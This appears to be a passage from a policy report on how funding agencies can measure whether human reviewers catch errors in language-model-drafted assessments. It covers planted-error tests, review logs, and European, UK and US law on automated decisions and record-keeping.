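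The detection rate also depends on which faults the agency plants. Suppose 25 of the 50 are wrong amounts and 25 are omissions, and reviewers catch 24 of the wrong amounts and 16 of the omissions. The overall rate is 80%. But if wrong amounts make up four-fifths of the model's real errors, the rate for real errors is about 90%, and if omissions make up four-fifths, it is about 70%. The agency can use its blind second reviews to estimate the real mix.

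### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long tested their screeners with planted threats. At many of them, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who spots the false threat learns immediately that it was a test. Without these tests, screeners would get almost no feedback, because real threats are rare.

Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there, although their ability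 to tell targets from harmless objects did not consistently change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller.

In these experiments, people searched images, often for a few seconds each. Checking a 50-page application is a different task, and none of the experiments tested people checking a language model's work. If the effect carries over, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as models improve. An agency that measured an 80% detection rate with its old model should measure it again with the new one.

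Planting more targets can help people find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection of the more common planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the less common one rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, students did no better on a letter that the researchers never planted.

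Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result. Similarly, an agency that plants only wrong amounts could make its reviewers better at spotting wrong amounts but no better at spotting invented partners.

The researchers also planted a quarter of the images in that experiment, a far higher share of targets than an agency would plant. Adding 50 errors to 2,500 flagged items raises the share that are wrong only from 14.4% to 16.1%. Those 50 errors are enough to measure detection but probably too few to improve it.

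In Chen and Howe's simulation of breast screening, planting targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read each image independently, for the same total workload. With planted targets, participants found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing sign that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. A funding agency might accept some extra false alarms on large payments, but each one would delay an applicant whose claim was fine.

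The effect of feedback seems to depend on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every case made them even more inclined to answer that nothing was there, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Becker and colleagues gave students feedback only on planted targets. Planting targets helped even without feedback, but students improved on the less common planted letter only when they got feedback. An agency should therefore tell reviewers promptly about planted errors, especially those they missed, but not send confirmation after every ordinary item.

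Evidence from real airports is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rose at airports that adopted false threat images, compared with airports that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the adopting airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified.

### Staff trust and realistic tests

Planted errors may make reviewers feel that their managers are trying to trick them. The agency can tell reviewers beforehand that it plants errors, why it does so and who sees the results, without revealing which cases contain them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, and detection still rose.

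At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who miss too many fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they can work again. A funding agency would rarely have enough data to justify treating reviewers this way. If ten reviewers share 50 planted errors, each sees five, and someone who catches three could have a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. It would be fairer to publish only the team's result and discuss individual misses in private. If the whole team does badly, managers should first ask whether they have given reviewers enough time.

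Unrealistic faults are a problem even at airports. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 false threat images from one European airport. About 34% looked wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of false threats on average. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the rest.

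Most of the problem came from images of loose items in a tray. Screeners rated 65% of these as unrealistic in some way, but only 8% of the images with a bag. An agency can look for similar patterns by asking an experienced colleague to pick out the planted errors from a mix of planted and real ones. If the colleague can do this easily, the reviewers can too.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test, perhaps because planted claims reuse an installer's name or always arrive on a Monday. The agency should retire cases after a few uses and vary the faults. It can check for this problem by comparing the results with those of blind second reviews. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors but only 60% of the real ones that a second person finds, they have probably learned to spot the test.

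The method suits salaried staff better than outside experts, who would not want to spend hours on an application that turns out to be fake. A funder could instead test experts on short extracts during training, or have a second expert review some of the same applications blind.

### Review time, opened documents and unchanged text

Planted errors and blind reviews take weeks to produce results. Review software can give an agency information daily, but that information is much easier to misread.

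| What to log | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Twenty seconds on a long application | The fault was obvious on the first page | Leave the file open during a break |
| Source documents opened | No invoice opened all day | The reviewer had already seen the documents when writing to the applicant | Open every file and close it again |
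| Text left unchanged | Forty drafts in a row with no edits | The drafts were accurate | Reword a few sentences |

Review time is only loosely related to detection. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, planting targets raised detection from 68% to 76%, although students spent no longer on images without a target. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there when the researchers planted targets and 13.5 seconds when they didn't, but showed no clear gain in their ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In other studies, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the extra misses. An agency should look into very short reviews, but it would gain little from setting a minimum time.

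A reviewer can open a document without noticing what is in it. In the part of the eye-tracking experiment without planted targets, students missed 32% of targets, and in more than two-fifths of those misses they had looked directly at the target. The log is more informative when it shows that nobody opened the invoice, because then nobody could have compared the amounts.

Researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients often measure how much clinicians change the text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of omissions, and the review *For the record* reports that omissions can be hard to spot in AI-drafted medical notes. An agency should at least count changes to facts, figures and scores separately from changes in wording.

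The agency can use its planted errors to find out which of these logs are worth keeping. Suppose reviewers opened the invoice for 42 of the 50 planted errors and caught 39 of those, but caught only one of the eight for which they didn't open it. An unopened invoice would then be a useful warning sign in the ordinary queue. It would probably stop being useful if managers set a target for opening invoices, because reviewers could open every invoice without reading it. A better response to a worrying log is a blind second review of the cases concerned.

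## What the law requires of the reviewer and the record

An official's signature on a funding decision establishes who is responsible for it. Whether the signature is legally sufficient depends on the country, the applicant and what the official did before signing. Under European data protection law, the main question is whether a person took a real part in the decision. In the United States, an agency is more likely to lose in court because its file doesn't explain the decision or because the wrong people made it.

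### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A public agency that wants software to decide claims alone would normally need such a law.

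Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, Article 22 can still apply to an agency whose officials sign every decision if their review is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An approver who confirms a refusal after reading only the model's comment has not considered all the relevant data, because the invoice is relevant too. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but regulators use them.

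The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored how likely she was to repay it. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA could make that argument while the bank said it hadn't calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

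Suppose a funder buys scores from a company, and the funder's officials reject nearly every application that scores below 3. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the company's score probably counts as the decision, even if an official signs each letter. The ruling applies less clearly when the funder runs the model itself, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. A court would still have to decide whether the official had a real part in the decision, and would probably look at similar evidence.

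The court did not say how much reliance is too much. The screeners at MIT Solve still passed about half of the applications that GPT-4 recommended rejecting on a matter of judgement, so their reliance might be within the limit. A funder whose officials follow the model 99% of the time would find it harder to show that they don't rely on it too much, although the model may be right that often. Results from blind reviews and tests with planted errors would help the funder show that its officials would have noticed a bad score.

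### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires an organisation to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

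A UK agency can now let software make most significant decisions alone, though stricter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

A weak human check therefore has different consequences in the EU and the UK. If an EU agency's reviewers only rubber-stamp refusals, the agency may be automating decisions unlawfully. A UK agency in the same position may be allowed to automate them, but it owes applicants safeguards that it has probably never set up, because it believed a person was deciding.

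### A homeowner, a researcher and a company

The Portuguese homeowner has the clearest protection. The claim contains a lot of personal data, and the 2018 guidelines give the denial of a social benefit granted by law as an example of a legal effect. A window subsidy is not quite a social benefit, but refusing €2,200 to someone who meets the published conditions very likely counts as a legal effect too. If an official confirmed the refusal without opening the file, the homeowner could argue that the software had decided alone. A homeowner in a similar British scheme could ask for human intervention.

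These rules do little about wrongful payments, because a homeowner who has been overpaid will not complain that no human was involved.

A researcher's position is less certain. In Nowak (2017), the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A score for a named researcher's proposal is probably personal data for the same reason. It is harder to say whether a rejection significantly affects the researcher, since the university is often the formal applicant and most proposals fail anyway. The argument that it does is much stronger for a fellowship that would have paid the researcher's salary for five years than for a £10,000 pilot project.

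CRANE's award panel never received the proposals that AI had rejected, so it could not provide meaningful human involvement in those decisions. If such a rejection significantly affected a researcher, UK law entitled them to the safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention.

A company that applies to IExp, the Portuguese export programme, cannot use these rules, because the GDPR and its UK version protect individuals. The application may contain the managers' names and CVs, which the agency must handle as personal data, but a refusal is a decision about the company. A self-employed designer who applies in her own name can use the rules, so two businesses in the same competition could have different protection.

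The company has to rely on general administrative law instead. Portugal's Code of Administrative Procedure requires officials to give reasons for refusing a request. They can do this by simply agreeing with an earlier opinion or proposal, whose reasons then become part of the decision. The code dates from 2015 and does not mention language models, so it is unclear whether a model's draft can serve as such a proposal.

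An official may be able to satisfy the formal requirement by signing a draft unread. But the agency would then have to defend everything in the draft, and the code treats contradictory or insufficient reasons as equivalent to giving none. A rejected competitor could challenge the decision over a mistake like the one in Marques and colleagues' sample analysis, where the figures contradicted the conclusion.

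### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems directly, whether or not a decision was fully automated. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. This is a modest requirement, since the experiments with drafted assessments suggest that even experienced reviewers defer to a model. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article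 requires reviewers to open the source documents or to catch a minimum share of errors.

Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's introduction gives social security and housing assistance as examples and states that the people who depend on them are often vulnerable. Annex III would cover a European version of Michigan's fraud system.

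The Portuguese windows subsidy is a borderline case. It helps with housing, but it goes to homeowners who can afford to pay an installer first, so it probably isn't "essential". Grants to researchers and companies are not on the list of high-risk uses. A doctoral scholarship that comes with a university place might be high-risk under a separate entry on admission to education.

A system on the list is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, and does not significantly influence the outcome. Systems that profile people never qualify. A benefits office could probably claim this exemption for a tool that turns scanned invoices into text, but not for one that rates how likely each claimant is to commit fraud.

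The Act originally applied these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, but the GDPR already applies. A benefits agency that buys a system now should still ask for the features in Article 14, because they will be difficult to add later.

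### High-impact AI in the US government

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. The main rules for federal agencies are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on access to government programmes. The definition covers organisations as well as individuals, so AI used to decide on a company's grant can qualify, even where European data protection law would not apply.

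An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. It must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements. They must stop using any system that does not meet them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

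These rules still apply when an official signs the decision, because AI can be the principal basis for a decision that a person formally makes. But each agency classifies its own systems, and applicants may never learn the result. An industry lawyer interviewed for Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) expects more companies to allege that agencies misused AI in awarding contracts, but says this could be hard to prove if agencies don't report those uses as high-impact.

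### A disputed Army contract

The article concerns a lawsuit by TRAX International Corporation, which lost a contract of roughly $450 million to support the White Sands Missile Range. Companies that lose contracts can challenge the result in ways that grant applicants usually cannot. But courts reviewing contract or grant decisions generally ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily, so the case is useful to funders too.

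The Army used a two-stage process much like a research council's. An evaluation board listed the strengths and weaknesses of each bid, and a senior official, the Source Selection Authority, chose the winner. TRAX first complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests over contract awards. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, GAO accepted that the Army had wrongly listed a weakness in TRAX's bid but considered the error harmless. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) lists the protest as denied.

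TRAX then filed a complaint with the US Court of Federal Claims in late July, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026). It argued that the weakness looked like an AI hallucination. The weakness referred to things that were not in TRAX's bid, and TRAX alleged that nobody on the board had checked it. The Army replied that the senior official had not used AI to evaluate the bids. According to TRAX, the Army would not say whether the board had used it, and the official had simply adopted the board's findings.

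If TRAX was right, the Army's answer was true but irrelevant, because an official who never uses an AI tool can still sign a report that a model wrote.

As of August 2026, the court had not ruled on these claims. Lawyers told Federal News Network that if the lawsuit survived a motion to dismiss, TRAX might be able to make the Army disclose how it had used AI. Much depends on what is in the record, the documents the court uses to review the decision. If an agency leaves a document out, the other side may never see it.

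Under the court's usual test, a document can belong in the record even if nobody relied on it. *Westwind Partners LLP et al. Plaintiffs v. The United States* (2025), an earlier case that did not involve AI, states that a company must give clear evidence that the agency "generated or considered" the missing material, and an official can consider a document without relying on it.

Wording that matches a model's draft could be part of that evidence. If an American agency's summaries matched the model's drafts as closely as IExp's did, the agency would struggle to persuade a court that the drafts had played no part.

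Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much these disputes will change. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person "meaningfully reviewed and stood behind" what the AI produced. He probably overstates the requirement, since a company protesting an award still has to show that the agency acted arbitrarily, and no federal rule specifically governs AI in bid evaluations. In another protest, which GAO decided in January 2026, the company raised the use of AI and then dropped the argument. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that the company lacked the information to support its claims.

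The same law firm points out that some agencies reserve all final judgements for government staff, but that this wording does not prevent hallucinations or bias in the material those staff receive. Jessica Tillipman gives a hypothetical example in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. An understaffed official receives a 50-page AI report that rates the bids and recommends a winner. The official reads it, finds no apparent errors and adopts it. If a losing company sues, the record has to show how the agency weighed technical quality against price. The official accepted the report's trade-off without working through it, and may be unable to defend it.

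### The humanities grants

In 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to help choose many of the grants. Scholarly organisations and the Authors Guild sued.

Court papers show that the staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The model had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in less than 120 characters, or about 20 words. The question did not define DEI, and "at all" was broad enough that almost anything about women, religion or race could get a yes. A short description also leaves out most of what a reviewer would need to judge a project.

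CBS News reports that the staff acknowledged that they examined no applications or underlying materials when deciding which grants to flag. They also used ChatGPT to help write rationales for ending grants. The rationales could not be evidence that anyone had considered the projects, because neither the staff nor the model had read the applications.

On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled that the law governing the NEH did not authorise DOGE's grant terminations and that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. It also ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants and prohibited the government from reallocating the more than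 $100 million involved, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

A reviewer who read every application in full could have caught grants that ChatGPT had misclassified, but the terminations would still have been unlawful, because the staff lacked the authority to end the grants and the government was choosing grants by their viewpoint. Before an agency considers how well a reviewer checks the model's answers, it needs to establish that the reviewer has the legal power to decide and that the agency may lawfully ask the model that question.

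### What to record for each case

None of these laws fully lists what an agency should record about an AI-assisted decision. Some require a particular entry, and others raise questions that the agency could not answer without one. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so an EU agency that says its reviewers take a real part in decisions should be able to prove it.

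| Entry | What to keep | Which rule calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, settings and instructions | The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs; US agencies need it to test and monitor high-impact AI |
| Input | The form fields and documents that the model received | The GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision |
| Output | The full text, scores and labels, including drafts that nobody used | The US Court of Federal Claims' test for the record, in contract cases; SCHUFA, to show how far officials relied on a score |
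| What the reviewer saw, and when | The screen or report, with times | "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law; the same US test, which asks what officials considered |
| Sources opened | Each document, with times | The 2018 GDPR guidelines on considering all relevant data; US review of whether a decision was arbitrary |
| Changes made | The values or text before and after | Article 14's power to override; "meaningful human involvement" |
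| Reasons | A short explanation that refers to the evidence | Portugal's administrative code; US review of whether a decision was arbitrary |

The Court of Justice described the GDPR's right to an explanation in a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A person subject to an automated decision can ask for a clear account of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data, and a formula alone is not enough. A funding agency cannot give this account if it has kept only the final score.

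The model's output needs to be in the file because the agency may be unable to produce it again. A language model can answer the same question differently the next day, and the supplier may withdraw the version the agency used. The file also needs the instructions given to the model, because if staff changed them halfway through a competition, the agency would need to know which applicants each version affected. National Law Review warns that evaluators who relied on AI may be unable to explain which prompts they used, whether anyone verified the results, or whether they treated all bidders alike.

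A good record for the homeowner who entered €1,230 instead of €1,000 would be short. It would contain the model's version and instructions, the form, the invoice, and the output "amounts match". It would also show that the reviewer wrote down an amount at 10:02, saw the model's comment at 10:04 and changed the eligible amount from €1,230 to €1,000, with the reason "VAT of €230 on the invoice". The times would show that the reviewer reached the figure before seeing the model's comment.

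If the model passed an invoice and the reviewer never opened it, the record should show that. Some software attaches an official's name to a whole batch of payments when the official clicks once. The resulting record suggests that a person checked every claim, and an auditor cannot tell which ones nobody looked at.

The software can record most of these entries, so the reviewer has to write only the reasons, which took about a minute per score in the earlier example. The log of opened documents is personal data about the reviewer, so an agency in the EU or UK must tell staff what it collects and why, and limit who can see the log.

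The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for most funding decisions. EU rules for regional funds require agencies to keep supporting documents for five years from the end of the year of the last payment, and the people wrongly accused in Michigan waited nearly nine years for a settlement. Because the GDPR does not allow an agency to keep personal data indefinitely in case they are needed, a sensible limit is the period during which someone can still appeal, sue, audit the payment or reclaim the money.

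An agency can test its records by picking a few refusals from the previous year and giving the files to an official who did not work on them. That official should be able to tell, without calling the reviewer, what the model produced, what the reviewer checked and why the agency refused the applicant.
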